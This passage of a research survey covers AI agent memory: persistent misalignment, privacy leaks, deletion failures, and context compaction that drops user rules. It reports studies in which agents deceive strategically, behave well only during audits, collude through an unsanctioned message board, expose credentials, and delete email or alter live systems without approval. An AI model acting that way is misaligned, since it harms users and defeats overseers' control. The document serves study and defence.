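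A test with a clean memory can miss harmful behaviour. In the control runs by Das and colleagues, which used neutral prompts in both sessions, no model ever pursued the harmful goal, so every model would have passed. A test can also come too early. In one experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent that was accumulating experience behaved safely until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that an aligned agent might pass along a harmful entry without acting on it, so testers who watched only that agent's behaviour would miss the problem.

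Tests before release still show how a model behaves without the extra memory, and developers can repeat them later with the real memory store. Repeating them takes more work, and the Redwood essay notes that the testing team may by then be busy with the next model. If only the store has changed, developers can also clear it to return the agent to the state they tested.

### Other risks and benefits of remembering events

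In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) identifies four risks of giving agents a record of past events. Most of these can arise without the agent acquiring a new goal.

Memory can help an agent deceive people. An agent can deny something without any memory, but to keep up a false story for weeks it has to remember what it did and what it told people. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to act illegally in a simulation. The model used strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is only indirect evidence about long-term memory, because a scratchpad is closer to working memory.

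An agent may also keep information that people don't want kept. One family member could use a household robot's memories to spy on the others, a company could collect commercially valuable details about its customers, and a government could search the memories for signs of political organising.

Memory also makes behaviour harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance which events an agent will witness or how it will reuse them. In DeChant's example, a robot sees its owner go to the flat next door to borrow sugar. When later asked to bake cookies, the robot walks into the neighbour's flat, because it didn't understand that its owner had asked permission first. Retrieved memories might also weaken a model's safety training. Researchers have overridden that training by placing several hundred examples in a model's context, and DeChant suggests that a harness could accidentally assemble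 a similar set when it retrieves past episodes.

His remaining concern is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. An agent that remembers earlier safety audits might learn when audits happen or what they contain, and behave well only during them.

DeChant sets several benefits against these risks. People can't watch everything an agent does, but they could use its memories to monitor it and check that nobody has used it for a forbidden purpose. Explaining why an agent did something also starts with an accurate account of what it did. And if agents plan by reusing past episodes, people could shape their behaviour by adding or removing episodes.

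He also argues that an agent's own history is unusually easy to control. An agent can find a fact online even after a developer removes it from the model's training data, but the internet has no record of what the agent did in earlier tasks. Developers have this control only if the history stays in one place and does not also appear in shared documents or code.

DeChant proposes four design principles to keep the benefits of memory and reduce its risks, including that people should be able to interpret memories and that agents should not be able to edit them. He reports no experiments but calls for tests comparing agents with and without memory.

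### Measuring the effect of harmless memories

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Remembering More, Risking More* to find out whether ordinary memories make an agent less safe as they build up, even when nobody is attacking it. In one of their examples, an office assistant at a medical practice stores notes about Patient A's diabetes treatment. Months later, Patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication, and the assistant includes details from Patient A's records in its reply.

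Counting an agent's violations over time can mislead about memory's effect, because the count could rise from harder tasks as well as from a fuller memory. In one study, researchers ran an email agent on the mailbox of one Enron employee, which contained 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. The agent's violations mounted up, but so did those of an agent with no memory. Enron was approaching collapse during this period, and its emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.

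Their main experiment kept the test emails the same and changed only the amount of memory:

1. They reset the agent and replayed the beginning of a stream of emails to build up its memory.
2. They took a read-only snapshot of that memory, so that the test itself could not add to it.
3. They gave the agent 40 fixed test emails, called probes.
4. They gave the same probes to the same model without any memory.
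5. They repeated the process with a longer part of the stream, at intervals of 200 interactions.

A violation might be a leak of private information, an unauthorised commitment or harmful advice. The researchers counted it as memory-induced if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. The rate was the share of probes that met all three conditions, so 12 of the 40 probes would give a rate of 0.3.

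They used the Enron emails and two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each. One stream came from a fictional medical practice with 13 overlapping storylines. The other came from a university registrar's office, where many students had similar names or circumstances. The researchers compared eight memory designs:

| Design | What it stores | What it retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| Full Memory | Every interaction | Everything, in order |
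| Short-Term Memory | A fixed number of recent interactions | The latest items |
| Long-Term Memory | Every interaction | Items closest in meaning to the new email |
| Generative Agents | Interactions and conclusions drawn from them | Items ranked by recency, importance and similarity |
| MemoryBank | Summaries that replace the original events | Summaries close in meaning to the new email |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Each interaction and a summary of it | Similar items, often as summaries |
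| MemGPT | Several tiers, with repeated summaries of older material | Similar items within the tiers |
| MemTree | A tree whose upper levels summarise the lower ones | Similar branches, largely regardless of age |

Violation rates typically rose as memory grew. They rose more for MemTree, Self-Controlled Memory, Generative Agents and Long-Term Memory, which all search widely through the past, reaching about 0.3 to 0.5 on the synthetic streams. The rate for Short-Term Memory stayed flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

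For the stress test, the researchers selected harmless emails that had already caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot run. The rates of 30% to 50% therefore don't show how often an office assistant would make such mistakes across all its replies. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 ordinary emails caused a violation in the pilot. A design that then failed on 16 of those 40 would have a rate of 40%, but if it handled the other 960 safely, it would have failed on only 1.6% of all the emails. The researchers also tested a random sample of harmless emails and found the same upward trend at lower rates.

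The rates are probably too high even for the difficult probes. A language model judged the answers, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs, each containing one answer produced with memory and one without. The annotator agreed with the model on only 81 of the 161 cases it had labelled memory-induced, and on just 29% of those in the registrar data. Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound.

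They also argue that the judge's errors don't depend on how much memory an agent has, and so can't explain the upward trend. But in their own figures, the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe answers written without memory and about 17% of those written with it, so part of the rise might come from the judge's errors. The human's labels still show a clear increase, from 83 unsafe answers without memory to 177 with it.

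To test whether the order of interactions mattered, the researchers shuffled them while keeping the amount of memory and the probes the same. Shuffling blocks of 50 interactions largely preserved the upward trend, and so did shuffling every interaction separately, although MemTree's rates fell substantially. The accumulated content therefore seems to matter more than its order.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues link the steeper increases to two features of memory design, broad retrieval and summaries. Broad retrieval makes the agent more likely to retrieve an old item from the wrong context. Summaries can combine facts in ways that none of the original emails support. In one example, two emails mentioned severance payments of 15,000 and 25,000 pounds, and a summary presented these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised 20,000 pounds.

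The evidence about summaries is weaker than that about retrieval. The researchers name Generative Agents as a design that often retrieves summaries, but they scored it only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Long-Term Memory never summarises, and its violation rate also rose steeply.

A second experiment used two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, which store memory as plain text files that the agent reads and writes itself. In each of 20 tasks, a note from the agent's earlier work, such as instructions for a system health check, could lead it to expose passwords or other credentials. The researchers used unique strings as the credentials and searched the agent's answers, files and tool records for them, so they needed no judge. Before each task, they added 0 to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes about routine software work.

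Violations increased with the amount of harmless text in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw, a difference of only four tasks out of 20. No agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

The researchers suggest that long memories draw attention away from safety instructions, and that frequent mentions of configurations and services make access to credentials seem normal. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the added notes were both long and about related subjects. The risky note stayed the same throughout, and only the harmless text around it grew. The accounts assistant might likewise become less likely to question the supplier's rule as its memory file fills with routine notes about invoices.

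Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that runs after the harness retrieves memories and before the model answers, and tries to predict violations. It compares the people and details in the new email with those in each retrieved item, and factors in how similar and how old the items are. If it predicts a violation, the harness can remove the suspect items, have the model answer without memory, or send the case for checking.

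The monitor caught 97.0% of the violations in the medical data and 98.4% in the registrar data, but the published scores imply that only about 54% of its warnings in the medical data and about 40% in the registrar data were correct. Those percentages also depend on the judge's labels, which were often wrong. The monitor beat alternatives that used medical and educational privacy rules, but it might not help the accounts assistant. The monitor looks for signs such as one person's details turning up in another person's case, and the note about small invoices doesn't name anyone.

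## Ways to limit what is carried over

The monitor that Al-Tawaha and colleagues built acts only after the harness has retrieved a doubtful memory. Developers can also restrict the store itself by limiting its size, its scope (which users, projects or roles share it), the kinds of information it accepts, who may write to it, and how long its entries last. This table applies one version of each limit to the accounts assistant and its false note about small invoices.

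| Limit | Example | Effect on the false note |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The memory file holds at most 2,000 tokens | None, because the note is one short sentence |
| Scope | Each supplier has a separate store | The note affects only that supplier's invoices |
| Kind | The store accepts only addresses, currencies and invoice formats | The harness rejects the note |
| Writer | Only the finance manager can add approval rules | The harness holds the note until the manager decides |
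| Lifetime | Notes expire after 14 days | The note has no effect on invoices that arrive later |

### Limits on size

A size limit is easy to enforce because the harness only has to count tokens. For example, when the memory file reaches 2,000 tokens, the harness can refuse new entries until the agent shortens or removes old ones, which loses detail.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much an agent remembered about a user and whether private data could be extracted from its memory. They took 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, and planted random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in them, each presented as the user's private token. The agent's memory held the user's full messages, a list of key facts, or one sentence per session. The researchers asked the agent questions about the user,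 then tried to extract the strings, either by asking outright or by posing as a developer who needed a dump of the memory.

| What memory held | Gemma 3 12B: correct answers | Gemma 3 12B: strings revealed | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers | GPT-4o-mini: strings revealed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

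Shorter memories leaked far fewer strings and lowered recall by only a few points. But Gemma still leaked 27% of the strings when its memory held one sentence per session, even though summaries easily drop random strings. Facts that the agent could paraphrase were mostly kept. Gemma's score for recalling them was about 0.44 with full messages and 0.43 with shorter memories, while its score for exact wording fell from 0.40 to 0.32. The supplier's rule about approvals would probably be kept too.

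### What a size limit guarantees

A size limit gives one guarantee that holds however the model behaves. Let H be the history of earlier tasks, M the contents of the store, X the new input and Y what the agent then does. The mutual information I(H;Y|X) measures, in bits, how much someone who knows X can learn about H by watching Y. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

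Suppose that H can affect Y only through M, and that M takes up at most b bits. Then:

I(H;Y|X) ≤ I(H;M|X) ≤ b

The first step holds because the agent computes Y from M and X, perhaps with some randomness, so Y can't reveal more about the history than M does. The second holds because a store of b bits has at most 2^b possible states, so learning its state gives at most b bits of information.

If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits. A 2,000-token note can therefore hold up to about 33,000 bits. A readable note carries much less, because most possible notes are gibberish, but the bound has to cover a model that packs in as much as it can.

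This guarantee is useful for keeping secrets. A random five-digit door code takes 16.6 bits. A store that holds only 8 bits has 256 possible states, so an agent that relies on it can guess the code correctly at most 256 times in 100,000, or about 0.26% of the time.

Limiting the amount of information carried over is much less useful for preventing bad decisions. The accounts case depends on a single bit, "second approval needed: no", so a developer could shrink the store from 33,000 bits to one and still leave room for the mistake. The assistant can also reuse that bit. If it reads the bit before paying each of 200 invoices for 480 dollars, it pays out 96,000 dollars without a second approval, even though at most one bit has carried over. To limit the harm, developers have to limit which decisions the stored information can affect.

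### Routes around the store

The guarantee also depends on the store being the only route from earlier tasks to later ones. If the agent can also read a shared file of f bits that it edited last week, the bound rises to b + f. One megabyte of code adds 8 million bits, about 240 times the capacity of the 2,000-token note. If the harness instead pastes the file into the new input, X, the bound stays at b but does not count what the file carries over, because the calculation treats everything in X as already known.

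In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) describe mathematically how an agent's surroundings can serve as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent observed something else earlier. For example, a reader who finds a folded page corner knows she has had the book open before. They prove that an agent can drop at least one observation from any history containing an artifact without losing information about what it will observe next.

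They also tested simple learning agents that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible path to the goal earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. The researchers drew that path themselves, but in another experiment the agent created the path as it moved, and they again found evidence that the path reduced the memory needed. The agents were not told to treat the path as memory. They are far simpler than language models, so the result shows only that the effect is possible. However, a language-model agent that edits shared files leaves much more detailed traces than a path.

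Agents can also share information through channels that nobody planned. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe supposedly isolated OpenAI agents that coordinated through an unsanctioned message board.

Before relying on any limit, a developer needs a list of every place where one task can write and a later task can read.

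### Limits on scope

Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* recommends a separate memory for each user, agent and tenant (an organisation that uses the service). It advises developers to enforce the separation with access lists, restricted credentials and encryption, and not to rely on prompt instructions. A model that has another patient's notes in its context window may use them even if its instructions forbid it, but the notes never reach the model if the harness has no permission to read them. A separate store for each patient would have kept Patient A's records out of the reply to Patient B.

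Separation also blocks useful information. Redwood Research suggests giving copies of an agent several independent memory banks, so that a harmful entry can't spread to all of them. If ten banks share the work equally, a harmful entry reaches only a tenth of the work, but so does a correction, and someone has to repeat it in the other nine banks. Microsoft also lists the system's extra complexity as a drawback.

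A scope limit does not stop a harmful entry from causing harm within its own scope. If the accounts assistant kept a separate memory store for each supplier, the false note could affect only the invoices of the supplier that wrote the email, but those are the invoices that this supplier most wants the company to pay without checking.

### Limits on kind

A developer can replace free-form notes with a fixed set of fields, such as "currency". The harness checks that each value is allowed and rejects everything else. Under Microsoft's looser guidance, an agent's memory should exclude passwords, payment data and government identity numbers. The agent should store sensitive attributes, such as health or religion, only if the user has stated them explicitly, and may store general information, such as preferences and tasks, with standard safeguards.

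The supplier's note would probably pass that looser filter, since it contains no password or sensitive attribute. A form with no field for approval rules would keep it out, but a form can hold only what its designer expected. If the assistant discovers that one supplier sends every invoice twice, the form may have no field for this, and the assistant could pay the second copy next month. Adding a "remarks" field solves that problem, but the supplier's note could then be stored there too.

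False values can also enter permitted fields. If the form has a field for the approval limit, the assistant can enter 500 because the supplier said so. It is safer to keep approval rules in a settings file that the agent can't edit and have the payment tool enforce them, much as Leung and colleagues' graph of prerequisites would.

### Limits on who may write

Microsoft advises developers to verify that whoever is saving a memory has permission, to confirm that the user wants it saved, and to avoid automatic memories based on untrusted sources. The first check would not help in the accounts case, because the assistant wrote the note and had permission to do so. The harness would have to trace where the note's content came from, which is difficult when the model has a supplier's email, an invoice and the company's instructions in its context at the same time, since any of them could have influenced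 the note.

The harness could instead hold a note for approval whenever the context contained text from outside the company. An accounts assistant reads suppliers' emails and invoices in almost every task, so an employee would have to review almost every note. That would take time, and a busy employee might start approving notes without reading them carefully. Even a careful employee might approve the false rule unless the request also showed the supplier's email.

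An authorized writer can also be wrong. A finance manager who misremembers the limit can add the same false rule, and the agent has less reason to question it.

### Limits on lifetime

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends that developers disable, encrypt or purge stored memory once it is no longer needed. Its aims include protecting private data and preventing agents from reusing dangerous queries or old tool outputs. The harness can give each entry an expiry date or clear the whole store at set intervals.

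A fixed expiry date does not move when the agent uses an entry, whereas in ACT-R each use delays forgetting. But the agent can accidentally keep the information past that date by repeating it in a new entry. Suppose the false note expires after 14 days. On day 10, the assistant pays a small invoice and records that it followed the usual rule and skipped the second approval. The new entry lasts until day 24. To prevent this, the harness would have to give a derived entry the expiry date of its oldest source.

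Resets are more thorough. A reset clears the store, and developers who have continued training the model can also go back to an earlier version of its weights, as Redwood Research suggests. But a reset also removes every useful correction, and it can't undo a payment already sent. The time between resets matters too, because the supplier's note could cause harm for up to three months if the company clears the store every quarter.

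Short lifetimes also make auditing harder, as with Claude Code's deleted transcripts. Microsoft advises keeping enough history to investigate incidents and restore earlier states, but acknowledges that this conflicts with collecting as little data as possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that some systems can't lawfully or safely keep complete records. It suggests keeping records for less time, removing particular fields, or never collecting some information, as long as each loss is explicit and testable. Where the law allows, a developer could also move expired entries to an archive that investigators can read but the agent can't.

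### Deleting a memory and its copies

Expiry, resets and users' requests to forget all depend on deletion, but a single fact may exist in many places. The assistant may have summarised the supplier's email, converted the summary into an embedding (a list of numbers used for searching) and cached the result for faster access. Deleting the email leaves all of these in place. Deleting memory entries also has no effect on a model that developers have already trained on them.

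Products often split deletion across several controls. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that ChatGPT users have to delete information separately from saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of deletion, which also requires removing every later message derived from the deleted content.

Chen and colleagues introduced the Forgetting Residue Score to measure how far a system falls short. It is the share of planted strings that someone can still extract after deletion. The researchers planted a string in a conversation, let the system build its memory, deleted the string in one of five ways and repeated their attempts to extract it. They scored the original messages and the summaries separately and reported the worse result. These are Chen and colleagues' figures for the two simpler memory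 designs, with Gemma 3 12B first and GPT-4o-mini second:

| Deletion mode | What it does | Memory of full messages | Memory of key facts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Leaves everything unchanged, for comparison | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Original only | Removes the string from the original text, but leaves embeddings and summaries alone | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.22 |
| Original and new summary | Removes the string, then summarises the cleaned text again | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
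| Full purge | Removes the string everywhere and drops empty entries | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Redaction | Replaces the string everywhere with a marker | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

When memory held key facts, deleting only the original made no measurable difference, and people could still extract about one string in five. The result was the same with one-sentence summaries on Gemma, where the extraction score stayed at 0.19. Every method that also changed the summaries reduced the score to zero.

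The zeros in the deletion tests come from only 50 conversations per setting, so the true rate could still be a few per cent. The score counts only exact copies of a random string, while real deletion requests usually concern facts that a model can paraphrase. The researchers also didn't test whether information survived in embeddings or caches.

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had seen a secret code and then deleted the message containing it with otherwise identical agents that had never seen it. A single question recovered the code from the first group in 68% of cases in one test set and 64% in another, and never from the second group. These rates are probably higher than Chen and colleagues' because the summaries in this experiment were just the original messages joined together. In a separate test, the memory held only the parts of each code,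 in separate records, along with the rule for combining them. Three models rebuilt the full code in 62% to 99% of cases, even though a search of the memory for the complete code would have found nothing.

When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary that came from the deleted message, they could no longer recover any codes. But they had a complete record of those summaries, and a real system may not. They also found that a badly designed test can miss leaks. With one required answer format, the scoring software recorded no recovered codes for the model Mistral, although 77 of its 104 replies contained the code.

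An agent can also undo a deletion by saving the information again. In runs where the model Qwen could save a code it had recovered, it produced the code in a later session in 76 of 76 cases, compared with 64 of 76 without the new entry. The effect was small or absent in the other two models. A filter that blocked the new entry prevented this increase but could not remove the copies already in memory.

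Ordinary users can't choose a deletion mode, so they ask the agent to forget. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 such requests, along with models that kept the whole conversation in context. To pass, a system had to forget the information, resist attempts to extract it, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). This standard is very strict because one wrong answer fails the request. Measured only by whether the agent had forgotten the requested fact, success rates ranged from about 7% to 54%.

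Some systems could not delete anything and stored the deletion request as another message. Others removed too much. With GPT-5.6-Luna as its model, the memory system LangMem had one of the highest forgetting rates, 37.9%, but correctly answered only 20% of the questions about facts it should have kept.

Replacing a fact worked better than deleting it, succeeding at least 61.9% of the time for every system on the two stronger models. But the old value usually stayed in the store, and attackers could extract it. If a manager told the accounts assistant that small invoices do need a second approval, the assistant might answer questions about the rule correctly while the supplier's sentence remained in its memory.

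### Tracing every copy

To delete reliably, a system needs to know which memories came from which messages. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) cautiously counts everything in the model's context when it writes a memory as a source of that memory, whether or not the model seems to have used it. The paper proves that, under this rule, everything in the store that a message could have influenced is recorded as descending from that message.

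The proof has three exceptions. The information may already have been in the model's training data, another message may contain it, or someone may have copied it out of the system before the request. If the supplier repeated its suggestion in a second email, deleting the first would not be enough.

Ameur and colleagues' system encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of all its sources. Destroying the key to one message makes every memory derived from it unreadable, including copies in backups. In a test with 71 planted secrets, an attacker who obtained all the files and current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had its own independent key, and none with this system. Ordinary deletion often leaves text in unused parts of a database. The researchers also found that the memory tool mem0 wrote the old text of a deleted memory into its history table.

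However, the cautious rule deletes many memories. If users forget a random share p of their messages, a memory with f source messages has about a (1 − p)^f chance of surviving. When p is 1%, that chance is 96% for a memory with four sources but only 37% for one with a hundred. In the test, forgetting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the memories when the system wrote them after each session from the whole session and earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it wrote them from only four messages at a time.

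When memories are written from short passages, deletion therefore loses much less other information. In a smaller test, this approach also improved the answers, which scored 24.1 out of 100, compared with 12.9 for memories based on whole sessions. But the model in that test was small, and short passages may work less well for facts that make sense only over a long conversation. A system can also rebuild some of the lost memories by summarising the remaining messages again. Under the cautious rule, deleting the supplier's email would erase everything else the accounts assistant noted while that email was in its context, such as the supplier's correct address, until the system rebuilt it.

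### Agents without a long-term store

An agent with no long-term store has nothing to expire or delete, and a false belief formed in one task disappears when the task ends, unless it is written to a shared file. Tests before release also remain informative, because the agent builds up no memory afterwards. But Al-Tawaha and colleagues showed in their comparison that such an agent can still make mistakes.

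The loss of context can be severe. When Ameur and colleagues emptied the store, one small model's answer score fell from 12.9 to 7.1 and another's from 28.5 to 1.7. All the test questions were about earlier conversations, where an agent without memory can do little more than guess. An accounts assistant would lose less, since the invoice and the company's instructions contain most of what it needs.

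Corrections are harder to replace. If a bookkeeper corrects an assistant without memory by explaining that one supplier quotes prices without tax, the assistant will make the same mistake on the next invoice. It will also forget warnings. After an employee discovers the false approval rule, "this supplier has tried to change our approval process" would be one of the most useful things the assistant could remember.

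The company can put such lessons in its written instructions, which the harness loads for every task. These instructions are also a long-term store by the definition used here, but only people write to them. This seems suitable for approval rules, which are few and change rarely. It would be slow for people to record the many small details that an assistant picks up each day.

A company can also combine the two designs. Redwood Research suggests monitoring an agent with a copy of the same model that has no access to the agent's long-term memories. A monitor that saw only the company's rules and the 480-dollar payment could notice that the second approval was missing, because the supplier's note could not influence it. Processing each case separately would cost more, and the monitor might miss problems that only the agent's history would reveal. It might also block a legitimate payment if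 the manager had approved an exception recorded only in the assistant's memory.

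## What is lost or altered when working memory is summarised

A model has to write a memory, usually by summarising, before a harness can accept or reject it. Agents summarise their working memory either to shorten the context so that the same task can continue (compaction) or to create entries in a long-term store (consolidation).

### How the two processes work

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. By default, OpenCode works like this:

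1. After each reply from the model, the harness counts the tokens used so far and compares the total with a limit. Harnesses typically set this limit at 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. When the total reaches the limit, the harness asks the model to summarise the conversation. Its prompt asks for finished and current work, the files involved, the next steps, important decisions, and any requests or constraints from the user that should persist.
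3. The harness starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When that context fills up, the model summarises again, and its material now includes the earlier summary.

Other harnesses also delete old tool outputs or keep the latest messages word for word.

Memory products consolidate in different ways. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, reduced several of them to a common procedure:

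1. The harness gives a model the history of a task, with each message labelled as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool.
2. A prompt tells the model what is worth keeping, such as lasting facts, preferences, decisions and rules.
3. The model returns a list of short statements, each with a type such as "fact" or "rule".
4. The harness saves the statements, and a later task retrieves some of them without the original history.

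A bad compaction normally affects only the rest of the current task, while a bad consolidation can affect every later task until someone corrects the entry. But a bad compaction can also lead to errors in the long-term store. If the accounts assistant writes its notes at the end of a long task, it works from whatever the last compaction kept. If a harness saves a compaction summary and loads it into a different task, that summary becomes part of the long-term store.

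In both processes a summariser decides what survives, and the model that later reads the summary can't tell what is missing from it.

### Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent running on OpenClaw had begun deleting her email, although she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the harness had lost her instruction when it compacted the agent's context.

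Yue attributes the failure to a lost instruction. Confirming this would require the summary the agent was working from, since an agent can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context. Other researchers have confirmed only that compaction can cause this kind of failure.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on the incident. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. At first it complied. The compaction summary then left out this instruction and changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it took this as permission and deleted ten emails without approval.

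The same researchers built a larger test with 750 cases for each compaction setup. They varied what the instructions covered, how strongly the user worded them, and where and how often they appeared. On one set of cases, no setup kept more than 28.6% of the instructions.

### Which instructions summaries drop

Salle and colleagues looked at 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent and the harness compacted the context at least once. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then judged whether the next summary still conveyed each one. The summaries kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

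| Kind of constraint | Example | Dropped |
|---|---|---:|
| What to build | Add a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What not to do | Leave a certain file alone | 36.8% |

The summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what not to do roughly six times as often as they dropped specifications of what to build. A second judge, from a different model family, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19% but found a similar pattern.

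The researchers also ran agents on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The first message sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. All three models had been explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist.

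Developers who watch only task scores could easily miss that a summary has dropped a constraint, such as a ban on going online. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scores barely changed when the researchers compacted the context earlier and more often. An agent that forgets which feature it was building can check its own code, but the code doesn't record the ban. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the ban.

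The accounts assistant is in the same position. It can reopen an invoice to check the amount, but if an employee told it in conversation to wait for a manager before paying, that instruction may not be recorded anywhere else.

### What agents do after losing a rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents break rules that summaries drop. Each simulated session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by routine work and then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software checked the agent's final action, for instance by reading the address on the email, so nobody had to interpret the agent's intent. Each model attempted nine such tasks, three times each under every condition.

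With the whole conversation in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, they did so in 30% of runs:

| Model | Violations if it never received the rule | Violations after compaction |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
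| All seven | 47% | 30% |

DeepSeek did worse after compaction than when it had never received the rule. Chen thinks the summary made the forbidden request look like normal pending work, but the difference, 16 of 27 runs against 10, could be due to chance.

Agents' compliance depended most on whether the summary still contained the rule. For five of the models, agents never broke the rule when it was there and broke it 38% of the time when it was missing. These figures include runs in which someone had planted text to make the summariser omit the rule. GLM-5.1's good record also came from its summaries. On the five tasks involving company policies, it broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

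Compaction raised violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as "don't disclose a customer's social security number", by only 6 points, because models often refuse such requests without a rule. A model has no reason to seek a second approval, however, unless someone tells it that company policy requires one.

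Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries included the rule, but with a 15-word limit only 23% did. The failure also occurred outside Chen's own harness. With LangMem's summariser, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether compaction itself causes violations or only the loss of the rules does. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in simulated workplaces where a permitted way of doing the task was always available. In one task, an operator asked for a plan to undo a failed software release. The agent was to leave the live system alone and, if a trial run failed, wait for the person in charge. When the trial run failed, an agent whose summary omitted these restrictions changed the live system, while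 the same model with a summary that kept them asked for approval.

Across four kinds of task, agents broke no rules when they had the full conversation or a summary that kept the rules. When the summary omitted the rules, agents broke rules in 87% of runs. Those four tasks had some of the highest rates of rule-breaking in an earlier experiment, where the average over ten tasks was 62% and individual models ranged from 30% to 92%.

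So a shorter context does no harm here if the rules stay in it. But in another experiment with six different tasks, agents that could see every rule still broke a rule in 9.33% of runs where they had the opportunity.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents broke rules more often after a summary had dropped them, and found no clear increase. On ProgramBench, they counted each rule once in each stretch of work between compactions. Agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 dropped rules that later became relevant (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%). If dropping a rule made no difference, gaps at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

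This looks like a contradiction of the other two studies, but they measured different parts of the same process. Before a lost rule can do harm, the summary has to drop it, the agent has to reach a situation where it applies, and the agent has to do what it forbids. The chance of all three is:

P(harm) = P(dropped) × P(applies, if dropped) × P(broken, if dropped and it applies)

| Study | Is the rule dropped? | Does it apply later? | Violations when dropped | Violations when kept |
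|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ying and colleagues, four tasks | The researchers remove it | Always | 87% | 0% |
| Chen, five models | The summariser decides, usually with little space | Always | 38% | 0% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | The summariser decides | Unknown | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Salle and colleagues, coding sessions | The summariser decides | In half of cases | 29% | 19% |

In the coding sessions, the three probabilities are roughly 0.19, 0.5 and 0.29, which multiply to about 0.03. Agents therefore lost and then broke about 3% of users' constraints. Compaction did not cause all of these violations, since agents also broke constraints that the summaries had kept.

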